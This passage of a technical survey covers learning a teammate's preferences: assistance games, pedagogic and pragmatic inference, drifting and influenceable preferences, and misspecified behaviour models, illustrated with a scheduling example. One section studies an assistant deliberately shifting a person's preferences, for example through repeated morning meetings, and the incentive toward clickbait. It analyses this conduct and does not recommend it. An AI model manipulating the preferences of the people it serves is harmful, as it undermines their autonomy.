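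A teammate that maximises the sum of utilities has less reason to exploit what it learns, but maximising the sum does not guarantee B any particular share of it. Suppose A loses exactly as much utility from doing a favour as B gains from it. Once A knows that θ is +1, it can get B to accept an afternoon in return for a favour worth 1.1 instead of 2. The team's total is the same either way, but B is 0.9 worse off with the smaller favour.

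A cannot avoid influencing B, because any policy it commits to will shape what B does. Kleine Büning and colleagues' linear-programming algorithm at least rules out pointless tests, since A tries only policies that would be best for the team under some reward function that still fits the evidence. This safeguard is weak in the first few episodes, when very different reward functions still fit.

B may also notice that A offers a bigger favour after each refusal. B then has a reason to hold out for more, and A will overestimate how much B values mornings. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents have low regret, which rules out prolonged bargaining of this kind, because an agent that kept refusing good offers would do too much worse than one that had always accepted them. A colleague who thinks a few weeks ahead may not satisfy that assumption.

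## Teammates who teach, learn and change

A colleague who notices that A is learning from every proposal may use this to bargain, but may also decide to help. So far we have treated B as a fixed rule that turns θ into actions. A real teammate may choose actions to inform A, may be learning at the same time as A, and may change preferences over time.

### Teaching a partner who is learning

In an assistance game, two agents share a reward function, but only one of them knows its parameter. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a two-agent MDP in which the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_B, a_A) and the reward function R(s, a_B, a_A; θ) depend on both agents' actions. The first state and θ are drawn from a prior P₀(s₀, θ) that both agents know, but only B sees θ. At every step, both agents see the state, choose their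 actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected discounted reward, which is the best A and B could do if they agreed on their policies before B saw θ.

In their example, B needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and A's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. B first makes two items in any mix. A watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so B would make two staples if it ignored the effect on A. If A assumes that B takes its best option, A then concludes that θ is below 0.5, works with the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If B makes one of each instead, A concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, so B loses 0.02 on its own items but gains 4.1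 on A's.

One of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 in total whatever θ is. If B prefers staples, the alternative is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Teaching is therefore worthwhile when θ is at least 41/92, or 0.446, and by symmetry at most 51/92, or 0.554. If A expects B to teach, it takes one of each to mean that θ is anywhere in that range, and two staples to mean that θ is below 0.446, with a mean of 0.22 instead of 0.25. A's best replies happen to be the same as before, so neither agent has a reason to adjust further. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to 69.3, because θ is seldom so close to the middle.

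Teaching helps more when efficient behaviour fails to show much of what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot across a grid, after which the robot must act alone from a random starting point. A demonstrator who only collects reward goes to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who teaches also visits the second-best area. In tests with 500 random reward functions, robots that had seen teaching demonstrations consistently lost less reward. They did best when they assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable. A robot that assumes perfect behaviour expects the same path under many reward functions, so the demonstrator cannot show it which one is right.

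*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) calls the teacher's behaviour pedagogic and the matching interpretation pragmatic, after the way listeners work out what a speaker means. A learner that takes actions at face value is literal. In the scheduling example, suppose both agents care about the team's total and B knows A values an afternoon 0.6 more than a morning. B wants a morning only if θ is +1, and a pedagogic B proposes one only in that case. A pragmatic A can book the morning after one proposal, whereas the literal A of the earlier sections waits for a second proposal.

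Computing such policies is hard in larger games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the problem into one for a single coordinator, who sees what both agents see and gives B a plan with one action for each possible θ. With two proposals and three values of θ there are 8 plans, but with 20 values there are over a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that B knows everything A knows to choose B's action for each θ separately, which removes this exponential factor. Teaching also appeared in the solutions to the larger games this made solvable.

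### Reaching an understanding in one move

In some games the agents need hardly any of this planning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves next and the robot finishes. Someone who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the second, and pays no attention to the robot, can start with either block. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, a literal robot that sees a block at the side arrives at

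b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the robot still aims for the second shape and puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have been certain of the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore can't get it by any move, and the robot's posterior stays at 0.4 even if it considers the person perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method adds one round of reasoning. The robot models a person who expects a literal robot with slightly noisy replies. For this person, the two openings are no longer equally good ways to reach the second shape. If each correct block counts +1 and each wrong one −1, with b = 0.25 and the imagined literal robot's β at 1, opening on top gives an expected reward of 1.76, compared with 1.20 for opening at the side. A person who wants the second shape therefore opens on top,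 and a robot that expects this can infer after one move which shape to build.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for perfectly rational agents, this single round yields optimal policies for the whole game, however long it lasts, if two conditions hold. After the round, the best actions for each goal must not be best for any other goal, and using them as signals must not lower the team's payoff. The proof shows that, under these conditions, the pair does as well as a team whose robot knows the goal from the start, which no team can beat. The office-supply game fails both conditions, since three actions can't separate a continuum of values and B's signal lowered the team's payoff by 0.02. The scheduling game fails the first, although A only needs to know whether θ is +1.

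The block game is also the method's only test, and the researchers computed its results without human participants. The next table shows how often the team ends up with the right shape if people want the first shape a quarter of the time, as the robot believes.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who ignores the robot | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person who teaches | 75% | 100% |

A pragmatic robot does badly with a person who isn't teaching. Someone who wants the second shape and doesn't care how to begin opens at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a request for the first shape. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a general result for games with a common payoff, that a pragmatic robot with a literal person does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot still lets people obtain any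 result, whatever the robot believed at first. That is an advantage only for people who know how the robot will interpret their moves.

The learner's approach may matter more than the teacher's. In simulations with artificial teachers and learners, *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) scores each pair by multiplying the learner's rate of inferring the goal by its rate of reaching the goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a literal learner with an ordinary teacher scored 0.15. Making only the learner pragmatic raised this to 0.52, and also making the teacher pedagogic raised it to 0.62.

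### Learning what a proposal means

These results assume that each agent knows how the other reasons. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, drop that assumption and let both agents learn over T rounds. Nature fixes a sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T before play begins, so B may want something different every week. Each round has three steps:

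1. B sees θₜ and acts.
2. A sees B's action but not θₜ, and acts in turn.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and A sees how large it is.

In the third step A gets more information than it has had so far, since in the scheduling example it never finds out how much B liked a meeting.

A policy for B assigns an action to each θ, and a policy for A assigns a reply to each of B's actions. The α-assistance regret over T rounds is α times the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, minus the total reward the agents received. For α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, the paper gives efficient algorithms whose regret grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithms, and as √T if the agents agree on a codebook beforehand. In the long run, the team earns at least 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Halving the average shortfall from that level takes 16 times as many rounds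 under the first bound and 4 times as many under the second. If each agent has two actions and the hidden constant is 1, the first bound falls below one unit of reward per round only after about 25 million rounds.

The factor of 63% comes from the limited number of messages. Suppose that B's actions serve only as messages and that each of A's replies satisfies B for some values of θ. With k messages the team can use at most k replies, so it needs the k replies that together satisfy B most often. This is the maximum coverage problem. A greedy method, which always adds the reply that satisfies B in the most remaining cases, closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum at each step. After k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

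No efficient method is likely to do better. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which some k replies cover every case from problems in which no k replies cover more than slightly over 63%. An efficient learning algorithm with a better factor could make this distinction if one let it play the corresponding game with random preferences for long enough and looked at its average reward. This test relies on chance, so such an algorithm exists only if RP = NP, where RP contains the problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. This obstacle applies only to large games. With two proposals and two slots, A has four possible policies and can try them all.

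In the algorithms, B plans and A follows. B, who has seen all past preferences, computes a good pair of policies and plays its own half. A doesn't know this plan and runs a separate learning algorithm for each of B's actions to find the reply that works best. Whenever B changes the plan, some of what A has learned goes out of date, so B should change it rarely and A should adapt quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the assistance regret is at most the regret of B's planning plus what A loses while adapting to B's changes, plus a small allowance for bad luck. B's planning has regret of order √T and changes the plan about √T times. An agent that adapts to p changes loses about √(Tp), so A loses about T^(3/4). With a codebook, B can announce each new plan through a string of actions, so A doesn't have to relearn its replies. This lowers the regret to order √T, which no learner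 can improve on except by logarithmic factors.

A learns to earn reward this way without learning θ. It has no posterior over θ, only a record of which reply to a morning proposal has earned the most reward. If B proposes afternoons both when θ is 0 and when θ is −1, A books the right slot in either case and never learns that they differ.

The preferences may follow any sequence that doesn't depend on how A and B have played. Without this condition, no general guarantee is possible. In a game with three values of θ and two messages, where A earns 1 for naming θ correctly, a code chosen in hindsight to give up on the rarest value succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. During play, however, A and B randomise separately, and A can be more likely than not to name a particular θ only if it reserves a message for it. With two messages, at least one value of θ therefore has a success rate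 of one half or less. An adversary who knows how the agents have played so far can pick that value every time, so the regret for α = 1 is at least T/6. For α = 0.63, the same argument gives a regret proportional to T only with five or more values of θ. This doesn't show that learning will fail in practice, because teammates don't normally choose their preferences to defeat the team.

### Partners who do not yet know what they like

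B may also be unsure of θ. For example, someone new to a job may have to attend a few morning meetings to find out how they feel about them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game in which B suggests an option each round. A sees the suggestion and chooses either that option or a different one, and B then experiences a reward that A cannot see.

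If B already knows its preferences and only makes occasional slips, A can choose whatever B has suggested most often. If two options differ in value by Δ and B suggests them with frequencies f₁ and f₂, A's total expected loss is at most Δ/(√f₁ − √f₂)², however many rounds they play. If B gains 1 from a morning and suggests mornings in 88% of weeks, the bound is 2.8. For an agent that had to learn from its own rewards, the expected loss would grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

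The same rule can fail badly when B is still learning. Suppose B knows that an afternoon meeting is worth 0.5, while a morning meeting is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. B tries a morning first, then always suggests whichever time has been better on average. One time in five, the first morning is worth 0, and B suggests afternoons from then on. If A follows the most frequent suggestion, and the latest one in a tie, it books afternoons too, and B loses 0.3 a week on average without either of them finding out. Noisy-rational choice misdescribes this kind of error because it assumes slips are independent from week to week, while a learner's early bad luck can affect every later choice.

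A can prevent this by occasionally booking a morning that B did not ask for. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss goes to zero if A keeps trying every option, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follows B's most frequent suggestion. The proof assumes that B suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

A partner who learns badly alone may still be easy to help. Under win-stay, lose-shift, B suggests the last option again if it went well and otherwise suggests another at random. Alone, B would never stop returning to poor options. But when rewards are either good or bad, A can tell from each suggestion how the previous round went. A then knows as much as if it had received the rewards itself and can play the best known strategy on B's behalf. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this partner lost 3.5 units of reward with help, compared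 with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. Across the strategies tested, the more B's early suggestions revealed about the best option, the less the team lost.

These gains depended on A having a reasonable model of how B learns. When B used win-stay, lose-shift, assistance raised the reward by 3.75, but lowered it by 1.97 if A assumed that B already knew its preferences. When B picked the best option so far 90% of the time, assistance raised the reward by 2.13, but lowered it by 3.95 under the same assumption. The model didn't have to be exact, since an A trained to help this second kind of partner also helped the three other imperfect learners in the study. All of the partners were simple programs, and people may learn about their tastes in other ways.

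### Forgetting old evidence

B's preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to A, such as a new baby or a longer commute. If θ drifts slowly, unlike the types redrawn at random every round, B's recent behaviour is a good guide to the near future but becomes a poor one as it ages.

Suppose B prefers mornings for 50 weeks, then afternoons. By week 50 the log odds of θ = +1 over θ = 0 have reached about 16.4 on average. Each later week lowers them by only 1.2, so A keeps booking mornings for about another 13 weeks, and the team loses 1.6 in each. If A instead multiplies the weight of every past proposal by 0.9 each week, the log odds average only 3.3 while B prefers mornings, and A switches to afternoons about two weeks after B does. But A then never becomes certain of a stable preference, and a few chance afternoon proposals in quick succession can make it book the wrong slot, which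 happens in a few per cent of weeks.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) derives a suitable weight for training language models on people's comparisons of answers. If θ has d entries and moves by at most V in total over T periods, the weight is 1 − √(V/(dT)). For example, if θ is a single number that goes from +1 to −1 once in 200 weeks, the weight is 0.9. A lower weight increases the error from having too little data but reduces the error from outdated data. The paper's bound on the regret falls as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, about the same rate as for earlier methods for noisy but stable preferences. To use the formula, A has to know roughly how much B will change.

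Forgetting everything at the same rate discards accurate knowledge when only some preferences have changed. If B has stopped liking Monday meetings, A should become less certain about Mondays but keep what it knows about start times. *PEARL* (2026) proves that such selective forgetting adds less uncertainty than uniform forgetting when few preferences change. It also proves that a learner that never adapts loses reward in proportion to the time since the change. PEARL's method starts exploring again when its predictions fail, so it loses a roughly constant amount of reward for each change.

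### When the interaction changes the preferences

Teammates also influence each other. Kemp, Hongler and Gallay (2023), in *Stochastic Pairwise Preference Convergence in Bayesian Agents*, study two agents who want to behave alike. Each observes the other's behaviour, estimates the preference behind it by Bayesian updating, and moves its own preference to match. Without noise, the preferences x of A and y of B follow

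dx/dt = (y − x)/(t + τ_A) and dy/dt = (x − y)/(t + τ_B).

The learning times τ_A and τ_B measure how many weeks of evidence each agent's initial preference is worth. The difference between x and y shrinks in proportion to 1/((t + τ_A)(t + τ_B)), or about 1/t² in the long run.

In the scheduling example, A's preference for mornings starts at −0.6 and B's at +1. With equal learning times they meet halfway, at +0.2, and the team gains 0.4 from a morning, just as it did at the start. If A's learning time is ten times B's, A covers 17% of the distance, both end up at −0.32, and the afternoon becomes the right slot. If B is the slow learner, they meet at +0.72. A could estimate B's original θ perfectly and still book the wrong slot, because the right one also depends on how quickly each of them learns.

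With noise, the two preferences still converge, but chance affects where. If both learning times are five weeks and behaviour varies with a standard deviation of 1, the point where they converge has a standard deviation of about 0.32. In roughly a quarter of cases, A and B both end up preferring afternoons. A therefore can't discover their eventual preference before they interact, because it isn't yet settled. Kemp and colleagues add that the preferences may never converge if one teammate also responds to unpredictable outside events, or if each responds to a different outside signal.

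An agent that can predict its influence has to decide whether to use it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP so that actions can change θ as well as the state, with transition probabilities P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Suppose A knows that B dislikes mornings (θ = −1) and that four morning meetings in a row would permanently turn B into a morning person (θ = +1). Judged by what B wants at the time, those four meetings lose the team 6.4 and each later morning gains it 0.4, so the change is a net gain if the two work together for more than 20 weeks. Judged by B's original preferences, every morning loses 1.6 and A should never book one, whereas judged by B's final preferences, A should start booking them at once.

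Even though A has nothing left to learn about θ here, the right slot still depends on which θ counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every preference that the person could come to have. They compare eight rules for choosing among these preferences, and each has serious flaws. Serving the original preferences can prevent people from ever changing their minds. It can also make them miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Looking only a few weeks ahead would stop A from converting B, but short-sighted agents have other harmful incentives, such as to offer clickbait that people click on now and resent later.

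Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule allows A to influence B only if B would rate the result at least as highly as A's doing nothing, under every set of preferences B could come to have. If doing nothing means leaving the meetings in the afternoon, the rule keeps them there, since the B who dislikes mornings would object to the change. In many of their examples, too, the rule permits A only to do nothing. Asking B does not solve the problem either, because the answer will depend on the preferences B has at the time.

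## When the model of the teammate is wrong

Suppose B proposes mornings in 70% of weeks. None of A's hypotheses matches this rate, since θ = +1 implies 88%, θ = 0 implies 50% and θ = −1 implies 12%. A's model is misspecified because Θ does not contain the true value. A's beliefs still converge, so A becomes certain of a wrong value.

### Certainty about the nearest hypothesis

The convergence proof for finitely many hypotheses needs only one change. The KL divergence D(θ) now measures how far θ's predictions are from B's true action probabilities, which no value in Θ matches. Each week then changes the log odds of θ over θ′ by D(θ′) − D(θ) on average, so the posterior probability of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence approaches 1. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study this situation, in 1966, and proved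 that the posterior concentrates on the nearest value if there is only one. Richer models need further conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual requirement, that the prior put some weight close to the nearest distribution, is not enough.

In the scheduling example, the divergence is 0.082 for θ = 0, 0.116 for θ = +1 and 0.916 for θ = −1, so each proposal adds an average of 0.034 to the log odds of θ = 0 over θ = +1. After 200 proposals, the expected log odds are 6.8, or about 860 to 1. A is then almost certain that B is indifferent, even though B proposes mornings more than twice as often as afternoons.

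Individual runs vary widely around this average. After 200 proposals, the odds favour θ = 0 over +1 by more than 99 to 1 in 59% of runs, but they favour +1 that strongly in another 20%. So in about four runs out of five, A is practically certain of a wrong value, and which one depends partly on luck. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the extreme case, in which two hypotheses are equally far from the truth and a Bayesian may still become strongly convinced that one is better. A would be in this situation if B proposed mornings in 71.7% of weeks.

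If A gave θ = 0 and θ = +1 equal probability, it would predict that B proposes mornings 69% of the time, which is almost exactly right. But Bayes' rule assumes that a single hypothesis produced the whole history, so A soon puts nearly all its probability on one of the two values, and neither predicts B's proposals accurately on its own.

### Three errors behind the same proposals

A may be wrong about the possible values of θ, about how B chooses, or about which options B had. Each of these errors can produce the same 70%.

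| What A gets wrong | The truth about B | Team's gain from a morning |
|---|---|---|
| Θ lacks the true value | θ = 0.42, β = 2 | −0.18 |
| The behaviour model | θ = 1, β = 0.85 | +0.40 |
| B's options | θ = 1, β = 2, but B has no free morning one week in five | +0.40 when B is free |

If only the value is missing, A books afternoons, which is the right choice for the wrong reason. It would be less lucky if θ were 0.5. B would then propose mornings in 73% of weeks, the nearest hypothesis would be +1, and A would book mornings, expecting the team to gain 0.4 a week when it actually loses 0.1. (Grouping calendar slots that B values differently is an error of this kind too.)

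The other two errors are worse, because A books afternoons when the team would gain 0.4 from a morning. Allowing θ to take any value between −1 and 1 does not correct them, because A would then settle on θ = 0.42 in all three cases, predict B's proposals perfectly, and keep booking afternoons. This is a mild form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how they choose.

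A can easily be wrong about which options B considered, because A sees only what B proposed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller pack will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

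In their simulations, a person had a limited set of routes across a grid with patches of lava and demonstrated the best one. A robot interpreted the demonstration while assuming the person had a different set. The loss was how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch. The mean loss was between −0.04 and 0.04 when the person's options included the best route overall. When only the robot's assumed set included that route, the mean loss was 0.228 if the assumed set contained all of the person's options, and 2.059 if the person also had options outside it.

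Much of that last figure comes from a few disastrous cases in which the person chose the worst option that the robot knew of, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. For example, B may hate afternoons but be free only on Thursday and Friday afternoon, and choose Friday because it is less bad. If A thinks that B chose Friday afternoon over three free mornings, it will conclude that B loves afternoons. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should err towards assuming too many options. That makes the worst case less likely but doesn't prevent it, since A already assumes too many options in the last row of the table.

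### How far a small error can lead

No model of how people choose is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct estimate of θ. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one negative and one positive result for a learner that picks the θ under which the observed actions are most probable.

The negative result holds for any problem with continuous actions, any data and any assumed model. The true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model, in every situation and for every θ, and the squared error in θ can still exceed half of its maximum. Suppose the learner observes one action, a number between 0 and 1, from a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, actions in a tiny interval around that number are a billion times more likely. If the interval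 is narrow enough, this exception hardly changes the overall distribution. But it makes the observed action overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner misses this because its model doesn't include the exception. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the person's peculiarities have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

The positive result assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that each action's log-probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction for the true θ. If A allows any θ between −1 and 1, its model has c = 0.42. For the B with θ = 1 and β = 0.85, the divergence is 0.116, so A's long-run squared error is at most 0.55 and its error at most 0.74. The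 actual error is 0.58, which is within the bound but large enough to make A book the wrong slot.

Hong and colleagues also tested demonstrators with simulated biases, such as underestimating randomness or overvaluing immediate rewards, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the model was nearly right. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards the recorded play, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank. The results are encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, so errors in several rewards could not cancel out and go unnoticed.

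*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) allows all possible reward functions and asks which wrong models still lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes noisy-rational choice still finds such a reward if the teammate takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes optimal choice has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. If the learner must also rank all the suboptimal policies correctly, the noisy-rational model can be wrong only about β. A wrong β only rescales the rewards, but A needs the right scale to add B's utility to its own, so mistaking a β of 0.85 for 2 leads A to the wrong slot.

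None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small mistake in either can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Suppose a morning meeting gives B a free day the week after, and B values the morning at 1 and the free day at 0. B's discount factor is 0.9, but A assumes 0.89. A could then infer that B values the morning at 180 and the free day at −201.1, which fits B's behaviour because 180 − 0.89 × 201.1 ≈ 1. With the correct discount factor, the same rewards make a morning worse than an afternoon by about 1.

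These numbers are far too large for a preference of size 1, and a sensible prior would give them almost no probability. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for relying on log-concavity without establishing when to expect it. They object, too, to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

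Their own measure has the reverse weakness, because it ignores the size of the rewards. It treats θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 as opposites, although confusing them would lower B's utility by at most 0.01 a week. For a team that adds up utilities, the parameter distance is more relevant. A short list of moderate values protects A from large rewards that cancel out, but it is also the kind of list most likely to omit the true value.

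### A team that misread its opponent

In *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues (2016) tested a learner whose behaviour model suited its teammates better than its opponents. Four agents, representing friends who want to travel together, negotiate as a team with a seller. They all want a low price but may disagree about issues such as the destination. Before each offer, every member proposes a combination of values for the disputed issues, and the team votes on the proposals.

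Basic members propose any combination that meets their current demands. Bayesian members choose the one most likely to suit both the team and the opponent, which they estimate by counting. They count a value as acceptable to the opponent when it appears in the opponent's own offers, and as unacceptable when it appears in an offer the opponent rejected.

With dissimilar teammates, Bayesian learning raised the team's joint utility (the product of the four members' utilities) against all three opponents that made the team wait. Against Agent K, a hard bargainer, the team's utility rose from 0.174 to 0.209, and the opponent's also rose, from 0.397 to 0.457. Against Nice Tit-for-Tat, which matches concessions, the team's utility rose from 0.184 to 0.196, while the opponent's fell from 0.572 to 0.559. Against Boulware, which holds firm until shortly before the deadline, the team's utility rose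 from 0.254 to 0.271, while the opponent's fell from 0.505 to 0.489.

The members had learned about one another but misread the opponent. Close to the deadline, Nice Tit-for-Tat had offered only about 5 of the 4,200 possible combinations, too few to learn much from. Boulware offered little except its favourite values, so the learners assumed that it would not accept values it had not yet offered. More offers of the same kind would have strengthened this mistake.

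In another test, the disputed issues mattered more to the opponent than to the team, so giving the opponent's preferences more weight should have raised the team's utility. Compared with giving their own team's preferences more weight, it raised utility from 0.271 to 0.296 against Agent K, but lowered it from 0.340 to 0.300 against Boulware and from 0.259 to 0.192 against Nice Tit-for-Tat. The faulty models are only part of the reason, because both of these opponents concede near the deadline, which a demanding team can exploit.

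### Finishing a task with the wrong types

A team can finish its task even when one member's model of another is wrong. Suppose A and B only have to meet once, and B alternates between room 1 and room 2 each week, starting with room 1. A considers two types, one that always goes to room 2 and one that repeats the sequence 1, 2, 2. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict room 2 in the second week, so A meets B by then. But if A's only hypothesis is that B alternates starting with room 2, A goes to the wrong room every week, always expecting to succeed.

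Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can trap the learner in such a loop, where the learner believes that its actions will complete the task but only other actions would. They compare the learner with an ideal agent that knows the true types, and prove a series of guarantees for sets that are not critical:

- If the learner takes only actions that really could lead to completion, it has some chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent does.
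- If it only ever moves to situations that the ideal agent might also have reached, it is certain to finish whenever the ideal agent is.
- If it takes only actions that the ideal agent might have taken, and neither prefers finishing sooner, both have the same probability of finishing.

The strongest guarantee is that the learner is as likely as the ideal agent to finish within any given number of rounds. It requires a probabilistic bisimulation, a way of grouping situations so that the learner and the ideal agent move between the groups with the same probabilities. Software can check for one efficiently, but only if someone supplies the true types. The check can therefore help a designer learn which errors a system would tolerate, but it can't help A during its first year with B. The guarantees also apply to tasks that end, whereas a weekly meeting brings a gain or a loss every time.

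### Testing a hypothesis during the interaction

A posterior only compares hypotheses with one another. If A gives θ = 0 a probability of 0.999, the other two values fit much worse, but θ = 0 may still fit badly. A can check that fit directly. The probability that an indifferent B would propose mornings in 140 or more of 200 weeks is less than one in a hundred million. At B's actual rate of 70%, a standard test at the 1% level would reject indifference after about 42 weeks in an average run.

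Albrecht and colleagues developed such a test for types that react to the learner, for which simple counts are not enough. In each round, the learner:

1. draws an action from the hypothesised type, which gradually builds up an artificial history to set beside the real one;
2. scores how well each history fits the type, and takes the difference;
3. draws further artificial histories, typically 50, to find out how much such differences vary by chance, and fits a skewed bell curve to them;
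4. rejects the type if the real difference is too unusual, with a p-value below 0.01.

They first tried it on behaviours that follow a random sequence of action probabilities and ignore the learner. Over 10,000 rounds, with up to 20 actions, the verdict was right in close to 100% of rounds with most combinations of scores. With only 10 artificial histories, it was still right in 90% of rounds on average. The exception was a score that compares overall action frequencies, which seldom exposed a false hypothesis by itself because any two of these behaviours have nearly the same frequencies in the long run.

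In the scheduling example, it would be the only useful score of the three they used. The other two depend on the probability the type assigned to each observed action. An indifferent B is equally likely to propose either slot, so those two scores are the same whatever B does. The learner therefore needs several scores.

With adaptive behaviours, the test usually accepted true hypotheses but rejected false ones only some of the time. A false hypothesis may go undetected if it is wrong only about how B would respond to something A never does. Accuracy improved markedly when the learner acted at random, because it tried more things, but remained fairly low for behaviours produced by small neural networks, some of which were almost identical. If A booked at random to test its beliefs about B, however, it would make many poor bookings.

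### Wider hypotheses and slower updates

Once A has rejected all its hypotheses, it needs better ones. Adding θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5 helps if the only problem is a missing value. The nearest hypothesis is then θ = 0.5, with a divergence of 0.002, and A needs about 58 proposals on average to favour it over indifference by 99 to 1.

Albrecht and colleagues recommend adding a model that learns the teammate's behaviour from scratch, because if it eventually learns the true behaviour, the set of types will become uncritical. A could add the hypothesis that B proposes mornings at some fixed but unknown rate. With a uniform prior over the rate, 140 mornings in 200 weeks favour this hypothesis over θ = 0 by about a million to one. A would then predict B well enough to meet in the right room. But the new hypothesis does not include θ, so it does not help A decide which slot is better for the team.

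A could also learn more cautiously. In a tempered update, A raises every likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × [P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)]^η.

With η = 0.1, the same 200 proposals give θ = 0 a probability of 0.66 and θ = +1 a probability of 0.34. The mean of θ is then 0.34, much closer to 0.42 than the value of 0 that A would otherwise be sure of. But setting η = 0.1 only postpones the problem, since the expected odds are 860 to 1 again after 2,000 proposals. It also slows learning when the model is right, because A would need about 140 proposals instead of 14 to rule out indifference. Gradually forgetting old proposals, as A might do if B's tastes drift, keeps A unsure permanently.

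Neither remedy deals with a wrong β or a hidden commitment. To handle those, A has to assume less about how B chooses. Kim and colleagues' 2026 method requires only a limit on how much B loses through bad choices. If A sets the limit at 0.3 a week and treats mornings B could not attend as bad choices, then B's proposing mornings 70% of the time is consistent with any θ from −0.43 to 1. This range contains the true θ in every row of the table, but it doesn't determine the best slot. Under Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule, A should book the afternoon, which loses the team at most 0.4 a week, whereas a morning could lose it 1.03. To do better, A needs information that the proposals don't contain, and it could start by asking B whether some mornings are impossible.

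## Tests with software teammates, people and language models

A learner can succeed at recovering θ, predicting its teammate's choices, or raising the team's reward. Few experiments measure all three, and success at one does not imply success at the others. For example, the A who took θ to be 0.42 when it was 1 predicted B's proposals perfectly but still booked the wrong slot.

### Software teammates

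To check whether a method recovers θ, researchers need to know its true value, which they do when they program the teammates themselves. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) simulated a two-member search-and-rescue team. The Medic treats victims and can call for help, while the Explorer mainly searches. Both must be in the same place to evacuate a victim. An observer watches the team and tries to infer each member's reward function, a weighted sum of features such as searching, evacuating and standing by.

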